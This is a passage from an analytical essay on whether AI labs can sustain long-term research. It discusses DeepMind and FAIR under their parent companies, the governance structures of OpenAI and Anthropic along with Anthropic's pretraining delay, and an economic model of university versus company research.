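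The accounts also leave out much of what the lab costs. DeepMind's expenses other than staff fell from £564 million in 2023 to £102 million in 2024. DeepMind's *Directors' Report and Financial Statements* for 2024 attributes the drop in total expenses to lower charges from other Alphabet companies. It seems very unlikely that the lab needed so much less compute while companies were racing to train larger models, so other Alphabet companies were probably paying for that compute.

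Staff costs are a better guide to Google's support, although they include share awards, which make them volatile. DeepMind attributed the 2022 fall to staff costs, including share-based pay. Staff costs were about 23 times higher in 2024 than in 2015. Google clearly didn't deprive the lab of money, but these totals don't separate spending on long-term research from spending on improving the next product.

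### The end of the separate lab

DeepMind's leaders wanted more independence than the 2014 deal had given them. In May 2021 the Wall Street Journal reported that they had negotiated with Google for years over a separate legal structure, and had considered a structure that nonprofits use. They thought no single company should control AI as powerful as they hoped to build. Google ended the talks that spring.

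Alphabet decides how much to pay DeepMind, so the lab's becoming profitable doesn't support Analytics India Magazine's suggestion that Google's refusal was working in the lab's favour. The refusal did confirm that Google was in charge. By the end of 2022 the British company had two directors, neither of them a founder, and other Alphabet companies employed its whole workforce.

OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022. Less than five months later, Google announced that it was merging DeepMind with Google Brain, its other large AI lab, under Hassabis. He told Fortune that even Google lacked the compute for two frontier projects, so it had to put both labs' researchers and chips into one, the Gemini models. He has since described the merged lab as Google's "engine room", which supplies models for Search, YouTube and other products. In October 2024, Google also moved the Gemini app team into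 the lab.

DeepMind also changed how it described itself at the same time. In its accounts for 2022, its mission was to "solve intelligence to advance science and benefit humanity". In the next year's accounts, its mission was to build AI responsibly, benefit humanity and improve billions of people's lives, and it specialised in "AI systems development" instead of research. The wording of company accounts is weak evidence, but the change matches what Hassabis said about the merger.

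### Who paid for protein folding

DeepMind continued some long-term science under Google. The best-known example is AlphaFold, which predicts a protein's three-dimensional shape from the sequence of its building blocks. Biologists had worked on this problem for about 50 years. DeepMind started on it in 2016, won an international contest in 2018 and largely solved it for single proteins in 2020. It then gave away predictions for about 200 million proteins. Hassabis and his colleague John Jumper shared a Nobel Prize for the work in 2024.

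Alphabet paid for AlphaFold with no product to sell at the end. Hassabis credits Google with giving his team the resources and the time. But AlphaFold took about four years, less than the six or so that venture capitalists usually expect to wait. Its progress was also unusually easy to measure, because the organisers of CASP, a contest in predicting protein structures, test entrants every two years on proteins whose shapes have not yet been published. The results gave an early indication of success, much as a surrogate endpoint does in a cancer trial. AlphaFold therefore shows that Google would fund research with no obvious income, but not that it would wait fifteen years with no sign of success.

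DeepMind seems to have chosen many of its projects with the need to show results in mind. Hassabis said that he breaks a distant goal into ambitious intermediate ones, such as winning at Go. Hodson thought the publicity from these results also helped DeepMind prove its worth to Alphabet's executives.

In 2021 Alphabet created a separate company, Isomorphic Labs, to take the next step of turning protein structures into drugs. Hassabis runs it too. It has raised hundreds of millions of dollars, some of it from Google. The venture firm Thrive Capital led its first outside round in 2025, so outside investors came in after the original backer, as they did at DeepSeek. By early 2026 Isomorphic had 17 drug programmes, but none had reached human trials.

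### FAIR at Meta

FAIR also began with long-term aims. Mark Zuckerberg hired Yann LeCun, a pioneer of neural networks, to build a lab that would pursue major advances in AI. LeCun kept his professorship at New York University and ran FAIR much like an academic department. Because Facebook started the lab itself, its founders couldn't negotiate for an ethics board or legal independence as part of a sale. FAIR depended on continued support from Zuckerberg, who controls most of Meta's shareholder votes.

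Zuckerberg stayed patient with FAIR for about nine years, and the lab's work was useful to Meta during that time. Its researchers built PyTorch, software that much of the industry uses to train neural networks, and the first Llama language model, which Meta released in February 2023. Within days of that release, Zuckerberg announced a new product group for generative AI. Later Llama models came mainly from that group, which separated Meta's most valuable AI project from its long-term lab.

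Meta treated protein research differently from Alphabet. A small team at FAIR built a system for predicting protein shapes that was faster than AlphaFold but less accurate. In late 2022 the team published predictions for more than 600 million proteins. Meta disbanded it a few months later, during a wave of job cuts, and some of its members founded EvolutionaryScale, which raised $142 million in 2024. In November 2025 EvolutionaryScale's team joined Biohub, a research organisation that Zuckerberg and his wife, Priscilla Chan, fund as philanthropists.

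Zuckerberg therefore ended up funding this work again, but outside Meta. This suggests that he didn't object to slow biological research and that Meta had little use for it. Nelson's 1959 argument would predict this, since a company that sells advertising can't easily profit from a better understanding of proteins. Alphabet avoided the problem by starting a drug company.

The larger changes came in 2025. The Llama 4 models disappointed many developers in April. In June Meta paid $14.3 billion for 49% of Scale AI, a company that prepares training data, and hired its chief executive, Alexandr Wang, to lead a new division, Meta Superintelligence Labs. FAIR became one of the division's four groups. Wang told staff that FAIR would supply ideas for the large models that another group, TBD Lab, was training.

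In October Meta cut about 600 jobs from the division. The cuts affected FAIR, product teams and infrastructure teams, but spared TBD Lab, where Meta had put many of its expensive new recruits. Wang's stated reason was that a smaller team would need fewer conversations to make a decision, and so move faster, and that each person would have more responsibility.

Meta cut FAIR while its advertising business was growing quickly, whereas AT&T's successors cut research at Bell Labs when their main business shrank. Meta was on course to spend about $70 billion in 2025 on data centres and other capital projects. Cutting the 600 employees would have saved less than 1% of that, even if each had cost $1 million a year, which is probably too high.

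LeCun announced in November 2025 that he was leaving to start the company that became AMI Labs. He said his research had uses in many industries, only some of which mattered to Meta, and that an independent company could pursue them more widely. Meta planned to be a partner. His account makes the parting look friendly, but he had argued for years that language models would never reach human-level intelligence, while Meta was putting most of its effort into them. According to the press, he was also reporting to Wang by then.

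### Lost patience or finished research?

One reading is that both parents got tired of waiting. Google kept DeepMind separate from its product work for about nine years, close to the life of a venture fund, and Meta gave FAIR roughly as long before it built a product group around the lab's language model.

The other reading is that the research had matured. DeepMind had always wanted to build AGI, so it would be odd to treat its most general system as a distraction from its mission. Well before ChatGPT, Hassabis (2019) wrote in *From unlikely start-up to major scientific organisation* that as DeepMind's research matured, it was finding more chances to work with others for commercial and social benefit, often inside Alphabet. He was writing partly for his parent company, but DeepMind had by then worked on wind power forecasts, app recommendations and self-driving cars.

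The timing suggests that the maturity of the research doesn't fully explain the reorganisations. Google researchers published the transformer, the design behind today's language models, in 2017, and by 2021 the company had a capable chatbot that it didn't release to the public. It merged its labs only after a rival's chatbot became popular. Meta's biggest reorganisation likewise followed a disappointing model. If the state of the research had determined the timing, Google would probably have merged its labs earlier.

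Competition can also shrink long-term research's share of a lab's compute, even if the parent company is as patient as before. Suppose a lab spends $100 million a year on compute and sets aside 10%, or $10 million, for work with no planned product. Its compute spending then grows to $10 billion because it has to train frontier models. Keeping the exploratory share at 10% would now cost $1 billion, and those chips could be used to train the next Gemini instead. If the lab set aside only 1%, its exploratory researchers would have ten times their earlier compute budget but would still feel that the company had abandoned them.

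Which reading is right also depends on whether larger language models with further training will lead to AGI, which is unsettled. If they will, Google moved its researchers onto the last stage of a very long project. If LeCun is right that they won't, then to compete over products, both companies gave up some of the research they would eventually need.

On balance, lost patience explains what happened to FAIR better than what happened to DeepMind. Meta broke up a team with good scientific results, cut research jobs it could easily afford and told the rest of the lab to supply ideas for its main models. Google let Hassabis run the merged lab and kept paying for science alongside Gemini. But many DeepMind researchers, including David Silver, have left to pursue other ideas with outside money, which suggests that at least some expected more freedom elsewhere, though the terms on offer may also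 have attracted them.

Better evidence would start with how much compute and how many researchers each lab gave to work with no planned product, for every year since about 2018. Amounts would be more useful than shares, for the reason above, but neither company publishes these figures. A list of new projects would also help, because finishing AlphaFold in 2020 is much less of a commitment than starting something in 2024 that might take until 2035. If Google was only responding to an emergency, we would expect it to have moved people and chips back to exploratory work once Gemini caught up with its rivals. By early 2026 Hassabis was confident that it had caught up, but he said he wanted to keep the lab's close connection to Google's products.

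## Whether legal structure can hold investors back: OpenAI and Anthropic

DeepMind's founders negotiated an ethics board and other protections for their lab only when they sold it to Google. OpenAI and Anthropic tried to limit their funders' power before the largest sums arrived. Both took billions of dollars under legal terms that restrict what investors can demand. If such terms work, a lab could do long-term research even with impatient investors, because they couldn't force it to hurry.

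### Five ways to limit an investor's power

An ordinary share gives its holder a claim on the company's profits and a vote in electing its directors, who hire and fire the chief executive. Shareholders who want a product sooner can elect directors who will insist on that. OpenAI and Anthropic have between them used five mechanisms to weaken that power.

Under nonprofit control, a charity chooses the directors of the company that takes the investors' money. The charity has no shareholders, and its own directors must pursue its stated purpose. Investors can be entitled to most of the company's profits without being able to replace any directors. In the United States, state attorneys general supervise charities and can go to court if a charity neglects its purpose or sells its assets for too little.

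A cap on returns limits what each investor can receive, usually to a multiple of the original investment. Anything above the cap goes to the charity, so investors have less reason to push for profits beyond it. But a cap also makes waiting less attractive, because the multiple stays the same however long the money takes to arrive. An investor with a cap of 100 times can earn at most 58% a year over ten years, 26% over twenty and 17% over thirty. With a cap of ten times, the maximum over twenty years is 12% a year, about half of what venture funds want.

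Directors of a public benefit corporation have a duty to weigh its public purpose, which protects them if they want to give up some profit for safety. The duty does much less to restrain directors who prefer profit, because the law lets them decide how to balance the two. In Delaware, where OpenAI and Anthropic are registered, only shareholders with a large enough holding can sue to enforce the duty. The general public can't, even though the purpose is meant to benefit it.

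Special share classes can let founders who own a small part of a company control most of its votes. Investors often accept this. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*, cites finance professor Jay Ritter's finding that 41% of companies listing in the United States in 2025 had more than one class of shares, compared with about 10% over the previous 45 years.

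Finally, a company can let a trust elect some of its directors. The trustees have no financial stake, so they have no personal reason to prefer a quick return. Their power depends on how many seats they fill and on who can change the trust's rules.

These devices all deal with votes or payouts. None requires investors to fund the next round, employees to stay, or a cloud company to keep supplying compute.

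### OpenAI's donors

When OpenAI started as a nonprofit in December 2015, its founders and donors announced that they had committed $1 billion, though they expected to spend only a tiny fraction of it in the next few years. OpenAI later said the nonprofit had received less than $45 million from co-founder Elon Musk and more than $90 million from other donors, or about 13% of the pledge in total. Emails that OpenAI published in 2024 show that Musk had urged the others to announce $1 billion because $100 million would sound hopeless compared with what Google and Facebook were spending. He had also offered to cover whatever other donors didn't provide.

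In 2017 OpenAI's founders concluded that AGI would require billions of dollars a year, mostly for compute, and that a nonprofit couldn't raise that much. They agreed that they needed a for-profit company but disagreed about who should control it. Musk wanted a majority of the shares, initial control of the board and the job of chief executive. Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever, two other co-founders, objected that this could give him absolute control over AGI.

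Musk withheld his donations during the dispute, and another donor, Reid Hoffman, covered salaries and running costs. Musk then suggested attaching OpenAI to Tesla, his car company, which would pay for the research. He left the board in February 2018. That December he told the others that even several hundred million dollars would not be enough, and that OpenAI needed billions a year immediately. (OpenAI chose which emails to publish while Musk was suing it, so the selection probably favours its side.)

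The nonprofit's directors had all the legal power in these years. But OpenAI depended heavily on one donor, who could stop giving whenever he disagreed with them.

### A limit of 100 times

In March 2019, OpenAI created a company that could take investors' money while the nonprofit stayed in control. The first investors could receive at most 100 times what they invested, and OpenAI expected to set lower caps in later rounds. Only a minority of the nonprofit's directors could own stakes in the company, and those who did could not vote when the investors' interests conflicted with the mission. The company warned investors that it might never make a profit and that they would be wise to think of their investment as a donation.

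Khosla Ventures invested $50 million, reportedly for about 5% of the company. At the limit, it could receive

$50 million × 100 = $5 billion

An undiluted 5% stake would reach the original $5 billion cap once OpenAI was worth $100 billion, which must have seemed remote in 2019. In October 2025, employees sold shares at a $500 billion valuation. If later rounds had halved Khosla's stake, it would have been worth $12.5 billion at that price. Under the original cap, Khosla could have kept $5 billion, and the nonprofit would have received the other $7.5 billion.

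The cap therefore cost investors very little when they agreed to it, but a great deal once the company succeeded. OpenAI had begun to loosen the cap before then. The Economist reported in 2023 that the caps would rise by 20% a year from 2025. At that rate, a cap of 100 times the original investment would reach about 620 times by 2035.

### The board fires Sam Altman

In November 2023, four of the six directors of OpenAI's nonprofit removed Sam Altman, the chief executive, saying he had not been consistently candid with them. Safety concerns were reportedly part of the reason (Fortune, 2026). Microsoft had committed about $13 billion to OpenAI by then, but it had no board seat and learned of the decision only minutes before the public did.

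After OpenAI's board fired Altman, nearly all of the company's 770 employees threatened to leave for Microsoft, which had offered them jobs. Altman returned within five days, and the directors most concerned about safety left the board. The board had been entitled to fire him, but if the employees had moved to Microsoft, it would have been left in charge of an almost empty company.

Employees had a financial reason to want Altman back, because they were about to sell some of their shares at a valuation of around $86 billion and the crisis put the sale at risk. But some may have trusted Altman, or distrusted directors who gave almost no explanation for firing him. If the directors had made a persuasive public case, more of the staff might have been willing to stay, so Altman's return doesn't prove that a nonprofit board can never overrule people with money at stake.

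### Investors ask for a new structure

The investors could not vote for a new structure, but over the next two years they got better terms by making their money conditional on one. OpenAI raised $6.6 billion in October 2024, and the investors could reportedly ask for it back if the company didn't restructure within two years. In March 2025 OpenAI announced a $40 billion round led by SoftBank, a Japanese investment company. The total could fall to $20 billion if OpenAI hadn't restructured by the end of the year.

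In December 2024 OpenAI proposed to become a public benefit corporation, with the nonprofit giving up control in exchange for shares. The attorneys general of Delaware and California had the legal power to challenge this. After talks with both, OpenAI announced in May 2025 that the nonprofit would keep control. It completed the restructuring that October.

| | 2019 structure | After October 2025 |
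|---|---|---|
| Who controls the company | The nonprofit | The nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, which appoints the directors |
| Limit on investors' returns | 100 times for the first investors | None |
| What the nonprofit receives | Everything above the caps | About 26% of the shares, and more if the company's value rises more than tenfold in 15 years |
| What Microsoft receives | A capped share of profits | About 27% of the shares |
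| Directors' duty | The mission comes first | Balance the mission with shareholders' interests, but consider only the mission on safety and security |

The investors removed the limit on their profits, but the attorneys general preserved the nonprofit's control. That control may be weaker than the table suggests, because the boards of the foundation and the company had almost the same members at the start. If the foundation overruled the company, most of its directors would be reversing decisions they had made on the company's board.

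Musk tried to undo the change in court. He had sued OpenAI in 2024, arguing that Altman and Brockman had betrayed the charitable purpose for which he gave his money. Former directors testified at trial that Altman had misled them, but a federal jury ruled against Musk in May 2026, leaving the new structure in place.

### Anthropic's early funders

Seven people who had left OpenAI founded Anthropic in 2021. Many of its first backers already cared about the risks of AI, so they were unlikely to complain that the company was too cautious. Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype who also funds research on those risks, led its first funding round, which raised $124 million that year. Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook and a large donor to AI safety work, also invested.

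The next large investor was the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, which put in about $500 million. Amodei has since said that he saw enough warning signs about its founder, Sam Bankman-Fried, to keep him off the board and give him only non-voting shares. *Anthropic's S-1*, published by Augment, a marketplace for shares in private companies, puts FTX's stake at about 8% and the proceeds of selling it after the bankruptcy at $884 million. But that sum covered only about two-thirds of the shares, and the rest sold for roughly $450 million more. Because the shares were non-voting, institutional investors with no particular interest in AI safety could buy them from the fraud-stricken exchange without gaining any say in how Anthropic ran.

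Amazon and Google then became Anthropic's largest strategic investors. Augment puts Amazon's total commitment at up to $33 billion, including instalments that depend on milestones. Those conditions could influence Anthropic, much as SoftBank's conditions influenced OpenAI, even though Amazon's shares don't carry votes.

### Who votes at Anthropic

Anthropic set up its Long-Term Benefit Trust in 2023. The company wanted a legal structure that would commit it to safety and still let investors make a profit, according to the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (2023). The trustees would elect a growing share of the board, eventually a majority.

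By October 2026 the trust had the right to fill four of the seven seats, but one of the four was vacant. *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026) notes that the chief executive, Amodei, could break ties. If the trust's three directors had opposed the other three, he would normally have decided the matter, so the trust had no working majority until it filled the empty seat.

The founders gained much more power when Anthropic listed its shares. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed that October, sets out five classes.

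| Class | Holder | Votes | Claim on profits |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Public investors, founders and others | One per share, never more than 49.9% in total | Yes |
| N | Mainly strategic partners such as Amazon and Google | None, unless the law requires it | Yes |
| F | A company owned by the seven co-founders | 50.1% on most matters | No |
| T | The Long-Term Benefit Trust | Elects a majority of the board | No |
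| E | Employees other than the founders | Certain limited matters only | No |

The founders' single Class F share keeps 50.1% of the votes however many new shares Anthropic sells. Lichtenberg reported that each founder owned about 240 million Class A shares, and that 846.8 million shares made up about 5% of the company. By those figures, the seven founders together owned roughly 10% of Anthropic. All seven have pledged to give away 80% of their equity, which would leave them with about 2% of the company and still a majority of the votes.

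Investors agreed to this arrangement. The Information's *Anthropic Seeks Palantir-Style Voting Control for Seven Co-Founders Ahead of IPO* reports that the company asked its existing shareholders to approve the founders' special share. Those shareholders probably had little leverage, because so many others wanted to buy the company's shares. They also kept the same claim on profits per share.

Public investors could still gain control if the founders disagreed or left. When most of the founders can't agree, their share votes in the same proportions as the Class A shares. If 60% of the Class A votes favour a proposal, so do 60% of the founders' votes, and it passes. The founders' share disappears if fewer than three of the seven remain at the company for 90 days. Investors would then decide most shareholder votes, though the trust would still elect a majority of the board.

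### Who can overrule the trust

The trust can elect and remove most of the directors, who can replace the chief executive. Popular AI's *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (2026) notes that, according to the filing, the trustees have no authority over daily management or strategy. But Anthropic must tell the trust in advance about certain actions, such as transferring a sufficiently capable model, which gives its directors a chance to object.

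Anthropic said in 2023 that a large enough supermajority of shareholders could change the trust's powers without the trustees' consent. Some of its supporters worried that Amazon and Google, or an investor who bought enough shares, might use this to remove an inconvenient trust. Outsiders couldn't judge how easy that would be, because Anthropic hadn't published the trust agreement. As loops found, the company's charter at the time gave other shareholders no way to override the trust, so any such power had to come from the trust agreement.

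After reading the October filing closely, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz concluded in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (2026) that the founders will largely run the company for as long as they keep their special share, and that they can overrule the trust if the employees join them. If he is right, a large investor can't remove the trust by buying shares, but the trust can't reliably restrain the founders either, at least when the staff support them, as OpenAI's staff supported Altman.

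Mowshowitz expects the trust to run Anthropic once enough founders leave. He thinks it looks like a body for good corporate governance rather than for AI safety. In October its four trustees were the head of a health charity (who chairs the trust), the head of a national security think tank, a former chairman of the Federal Reserve and a Harvard physicist. They have a lot of relevant experience, but none is known mainly for work on AI safety.

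### A six-week delay

Anthropic listed its shares on 19 November 2026. Eleven days later Amodei announced that the company had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Pretraining is the long first stage of training, in which a model learns from an enormous amount of data. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes his reasons. Anthropic had decided that the next generation of models needed better alignment and security than it had achieved, so it wanted time to improve the model's behaviour and protect its weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) from theft. Amodei said no incident had prompted the decision. He called six weeks very substantial in a race where the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

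The delay probably has a much smaller effect on when dangerous AI arrives. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, estimated that it would set dangerous capabilities back by a median of two to three days, or about 6% of the six weeks. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, thought this was a slight underestimate. The effect is small largely because Anthropic's researchers carry on with other work while they wait.

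Amodei also promised, as an experiment, that Anthropic would wait 14 days after training each new frontier model before using it to research improvements to future ones. Lifland expected the wait to matter more if Anthropic continued it as AI took over more of the research. In the group's model, it would then delay the full automation of AI research by about two weeks and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by about four weeks. *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (Gould and Bostock, 2026) used the same model and found that a 14-day wait would delay superintelligence by 37 days. Each wait slows only part of the work, because researchers keep using the previous model, but the delays add up over several generations of models.

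Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, considers a 14-day wait hopelessly inadequate. He assumes that six more generations might be enough to reach an extremely capable AI. Even if each wait delayed the next generation by the full 14 days, the total delay would be only 84 days, far less than he thinks safety requires.

The delay is still some evidence that Anthropic would make sacrifices for safety after listing. A month earlier, Mowshowitz had read the filing as saying that Anthropic would not slow down unless the rest of the industry did too. Anthropic went a little further than he had expected by delaying a training run without an agreement that others would slow down.

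But the investors may not have minded. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, relays a Reuters report that the shares rose about 8% in early trading on the news. Shares move for many reasons, and some investors may have thought better security made the company more valuable. Either way, this wasn't a case of the legal structure stopping shareholders who demanded speed.

Anthropic also did not immediately need their money. It had just raised $81.3 billion from the listing and another $26 billion from a private sale of shares, according to NPR's *Anthropic says it will put humanity first. Will its IPO change that?* (2026). OpenAI, by contrast, accepted its investors' demands while it was trying to raise money. Anthropic may have decided on the delay before the listing, since the training run was due in November.

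We also can't learn much about the trust from the delay, because a chief executive with the founders' votes behind him could have ordered it even if the trust had never existed. To see whether the trust matters, we would need a case in which its directors wanted a delay and the founders didn't.

### Do these structures give way when money is at stake?

Critics can point to OpenAI, which dropped its profit cap once the cap was likely to cost investors billions, and whose board lost its authority after using it against a popular chief executive. Anthropic hasn't faced a comparable conflict in public. *AI Governance*, by the venture firm Variant, argued that a company can easily follow its mission when doing so also serves its financial interests. Its example was Anthropic's earlier call for the whole industry to slow down, which would have held rivals in place while Anthropic was ahead. The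 November delay is a better example of restraint, because it gave rivals time to catch up.

The law professor Jesse Fried objects instead that these structures can restrain investors too much. Unilever bought the ice cream maker Ben & Jerry's in 2000 and left an independent board in charge of its social mission. In 2021 Ben & Jerry's announced that it would stop selling in Israeli settlements, and seven American states responded by selling almost $1 billion of pension fund holdings in Unilever. Fried told Fortune that the board's members could do whatever they wanted, however much they damaged Unilever, and could not easily be replaced. *AI Corporate Governance and Ben & Jerry's Risk* (Fried and Reiter, 2026) applies this worry to OpenAI and Anthropic.

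Investors who fear this will probably pay less for the shares. Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* suggested that Anthropic's public benefit status might have that effect. We don't know what the shares would have sold for without it, but any discount was too small to prevent a record listing. A less popular lab might have to choose between keeping such a structure and raising enough money.

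Defenders may only need to show that a charter changes some decisions, not that it can resist every kind of pressure. If OpenAI had started as an ordinary company, the attorneys general would have had no charity to protect in 2025, and there would be no foundation with a 26% stake, worth about $130 billion at the time. Critics reply that the nonprofit had been due everything above the caps, which might eventually have been worth more. A chief executive can also delay a training run more easily if shareholders can't remove him for it.

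Investors in both companies gave up votes much more readily than profits. Anthropic's investors accepted almost no control in exchange for uncapped returns, and OpenAI's left the nonprofit in control once the cap on their returns was removed. This is fairly encouraging for long-term research, because investors with uncapped returns still gain from a distant payoff, and without votes they can't force the lab to abandon the work for something quicker.

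Whether the lab then waits depends mainly on the people who control the votes. Mark Zuckerberg controls them at Meta, and he still let the company cut FAIR. Anthropic's founders have similar freedom, but Mowshowitz read their filing as saying that the core business plan is to use AI to build better AI, and that the company will lose to its rivals if it doesn't. Anthropic's charter protects the founders from impatient shareholders, but they would have that reason to hurry even if every shareholder were patient.

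## How startup labs and university groups differ in incentives and staffing

AI researchers have been leaving universities for companies for more than a decade, even though universities seem well suited to long-term research. A tenured professor has no shareholders and can usually spend twenty years on one problem without losing the job. Some of the researchers who left have joined startup labs whose investors expect their money back in about six years.

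### Two groups and their terms

David Baker's lab at the University of Washington designs proteins, now with the help of AI. It made its first entirely new protein in 2003, and in 2024 Baker shared the Nobel Prize in Chemistry with Hassabis and Jumper. The table compares Baker's lab with Discovery Loop, Jeff Dean's startup lab. Where figures for either lab are missing, it uses figures from other groups of the same kind.

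| | Startup lab | University group |
|---|---|---|
| What it needs to keep going | Investors willing to fund another round | Papers and grants |
| Who picks the problem | The founders, who then direct the staff | The professor, within what funders will pay for |
| Length of commitment | About six years for investors; staff can leave at any time | Three to five years for a typical US medical research grant; a permanent job with tenure |
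| Team | 43 people at Discovery Loop | 10 to 25 students, postdocs and technicians in a well-funded biology lab |
| Engineers | Usually on the permanent staff | Few, often paid from a grant |
| Pay | Salary and shares | Salary, or about $50,000 a year for a Harvard PhD student in computer science |
| Compute | Up to $10 million for one researcher's project at Mirendil | About four AI chips at a time for a typical academic |

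Labs rarely publish how many of their staff are engineers. Goertzel's 2010 budget gives some idea of what a company might want. About three-quarters of its 33 posts were for programming and other engineering, and only two were for research leads. A university group relies on PhD students, who each need a result of their own for a thesis and leave after a few years. Maintaining shared software does little for a student's thesis, even if the project badly needs it.

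Parekh cites a report that Harvard pays its computer science PhD students $4,205 a month, while AI companies' offers can start at $1 million. According to Fortune (2026), startup labs often can't match the largest companies' cash and rely on their own shares instead, which recruits may consider riskier.

A startup lab can raise enough money from investors for years of research and still lose the staff who were going to do it. Axios' *AI's talent wars have a loyalty problem* (2026) reports that Lilian Weng was the fourth co-founder to leave Thinking Machines within a year. She wanted a more focused job and reportedly went back to OpenAI.

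Tenure protects a professor's job but doesn't pay for students, staff or compute. US computer scientists often apply for that money to the National Science Foundation (NSF), which approved 26% of proposals in 2024 and 19% in 2025. If every proposal had the same chance, a professor would have had to write about four on average to win one grant in 2024, and about five in 2025.

Allen and Taufer (2026), in *Who Gets to Do Computing Research?*, write that universities often treat grants as a sign of research excellence when deciding on promotions. Professors may then choose research they can get funded over research they think matters most. Allen and Taufer are partly describing their own experience and call for evidence on how common this is. But a professor who has to win a new grant every few years is in a similar position to a founder who has to raise a new round.

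### Grants that tolerate failure

In 1980 the geneticist Mario Capecchi asked the US National Institutes of Health to fund three projects. The reviewers liked two and advised him to drop the third, a way of changing chosen genes in mammalian cells. He spent most of the money on it anyway, knowing he would probably lose his funding if it failed. It worked, and he shared a Nobel Prize for it in 2007.

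*Incentives and Creativity* (Azoulay, Graff Zivin and Manso, 2009) studied whether scientists take more of these risks when their funder allows it. Standard NIH grants pay for a specific project, last three to five years and are hard to renew after a failure. The Howard Hughes Medical Institute, a nonprofit that also funds Baker, chooses people instead of projects. It supports them for five years, usually renews at least once, and keeps paying for two more years if it decides to drop someone. Its first review is fairly lenient, and the second depends much more on results.

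The economists compared 73 scientists whom the institute appointed between 1993 and 1995 with a group drawn from 393 winners of early-career prizes, most of whom relied on NIH grants. They gave more weight to prizewinners whose earlier papers, funding and careers resembled those of the institute's scientists. After their appointment, the institute's scientists published 39% more papers than the comparison group and 96% more papers in the most cited 1%. They also published 35% more papers that did worse than any of their own earlier work. We would expect people who take larger risks to have both more big successes and more failures. Startups that raised money in busy markets showed the same pattern.

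The institute also gave its scientists more money and prestige, and its judges may have seen promise that doesn't appear in the data. According to the research blog Nintil, the effect may be too large to be true, and a scheme for a small elite would probably not work as well for everyone else.

Universities' advantage comes from how funders treat a scientist who has nothing to show halfway through, not from longer funding. The institute's five-year terms are slightly shorter than the six years that venture capitalists expect to wait. Investors can tolerate failure too. Azoulay and colleagues cite a study by Tian and Wang, which found that startups with more failure-tolerant venture capitalists were more innovative. But Nanda and Rhodes-Kropf's model suggests that investors who promise tolerance will avoid the most radical projects. Some neolabs seem to have avoided this trade-off for now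 by raising $1 billion or more at once for radical work.

### Freedom in place of pay

Arrow thought society needed universities and governments to pay for basic research because when a company funds it, rivals benefit too. In *Academic freedom, private-sector focus, and the process of innovation*, Aghion, Dewatripont and Stein (2008) argue that early research would belong in universities even if rivals gained nothing from it.

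In one economic model of research, researchers will accept lower pay to choose their own work. A university can promise them that freedom, but a company can't, because once it has hired them, its owner will always do better by directing them to the most profitable task. The company therefore has to pay more, while the university's researchers spend some of their time on things other than that task.

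Let *a* be the chance that university researchers choose the work the project needs, *p* the chance that this work succeeds, and *V* the value of reaching the next stage. The average gains are

at a university: *a* × *p* × *V* − university wage

at a company: *p* × *V* − company wage

The company is therefore the better home when

(1 − *a*) × *p* × *V* > extra wage

Suppose university researchers do the needed work 80% of the time, the work has a 20% chance of success, and a researcher earns $100,000 at a university and $200,000 at a company. The wages come from an example in the paper, and the other figures are made up.

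| Value of reaching the next stage | University | Company |
|---|---|---|
| $800,000 | Gains $28,000 | Loses $40,000 |
| $10 million | Gains $1.5 million | Gains $1.8 million |

With these numbers, the project should move to a company once the next stage is worth more than $2.5 million. That value rises as the work gets closer to a product, because less can still go wrong. Aghion and colleagues give the example of a drug that will be worth $10 billion if ten stages of research all succeed. If the chance of getting through the last nine is one in a thousand, success in the first stage is worth about $10 million. In the model, research therefore starts in universities and moves to companies later, never the other way round. The model also implies that a company can't profitably carry out a long enough project from start to finish, because it has to pay for the early stages while the chance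 of reaching the last one approaches zero.

A company that takes over too early can make success less likely. In one of the paper's examples, a project has eight stages. If the first three take place in a university, the project succeeds 7.8% of the time. If a company takes over after the first stage, it succeeds only 4.4% of the time, because at company wages it is worth hiring only about two scientists for the second stage. (This example treats academics as costing nothing, which flatters universities.)

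The model depends on researchers accepting lower pay in exchange for freedom. Aghion and colleagues rely on a 2004 study by the economist Scott Stern of biologists who had several job offers as they finished their postdocs. Stern compared the offers each person received, because the best scientists tend to be offered both more money and more freedom, which hides the trade-off in comparisons between people. Jobs that let scientists pursue their own research, or encouraged them to publish, paid roughly 20–30% less.

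Aghion and colleagues think this understates the value of freedom, because the study leaves out people who would never consider a company job. But Stern found the same pattern among company jobs alone. Companies can evidently save on wages by offering some freedom, so they differ less from universities than they do in the model.

### Does this explain AI's move into companies?

*Attention (And Money) Is All You Need* (Akcigit, Chikis and colleagues, 2026) linked publications to US Census employment records for 42,000 AI researchers and found that the share working in industry rose from 48% in 2001 to 68% in 2019. Top pay in industry began rising sharply around the time of the 2012 image-recognition breakthrough, and academics began leaving faster around 2017, when Google researchers published the transformer. This timing fits the model well, because both advances brought AI research closer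 to valuable products, which is when the model predicts companies will take over.

The best-paid 1% of AI researchers in industry earned $1.94 million in 2021, compared with $392,000 for the top 1% in universities, both in 2015 dollars. With that wage gap and the same values of *a* and *p* as before, a company is the better place for the research once the next stage is worth about $39 million. A small improvement to a widely used AI model could easily be worth that much.

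The model fits less well with how companies recruited these researchers. In the model, companies pay more because they take away freedom, but Google and Facebook attracted academics partly by letting them publish. Scientists in the model also have no money of their own, so they must work for an owner who directs them. Sutskever and Dean raised money and still chose the problem themselves, although the researchers they hire may have less choice.

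More importantly, the model gives universities and companies the same chance of success, but AI research often depends on compute that universities don't have. Suppose the next stage is worth $1.5 million. With the original numbers, a university gains $140,000 on average and a company gains $100,000, so the work belongs in the university. If a lack of compute cuts the university's chance of success from 20% to 2%, the university loses $76,000 on average and the company should do the work instead. If the university's chance is still 2% but the next stage is worth only $800,000, both lose money. Expensive compute can therefore move some early research into companies too soon and prevent some of it from happening at all.

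### Four chips each

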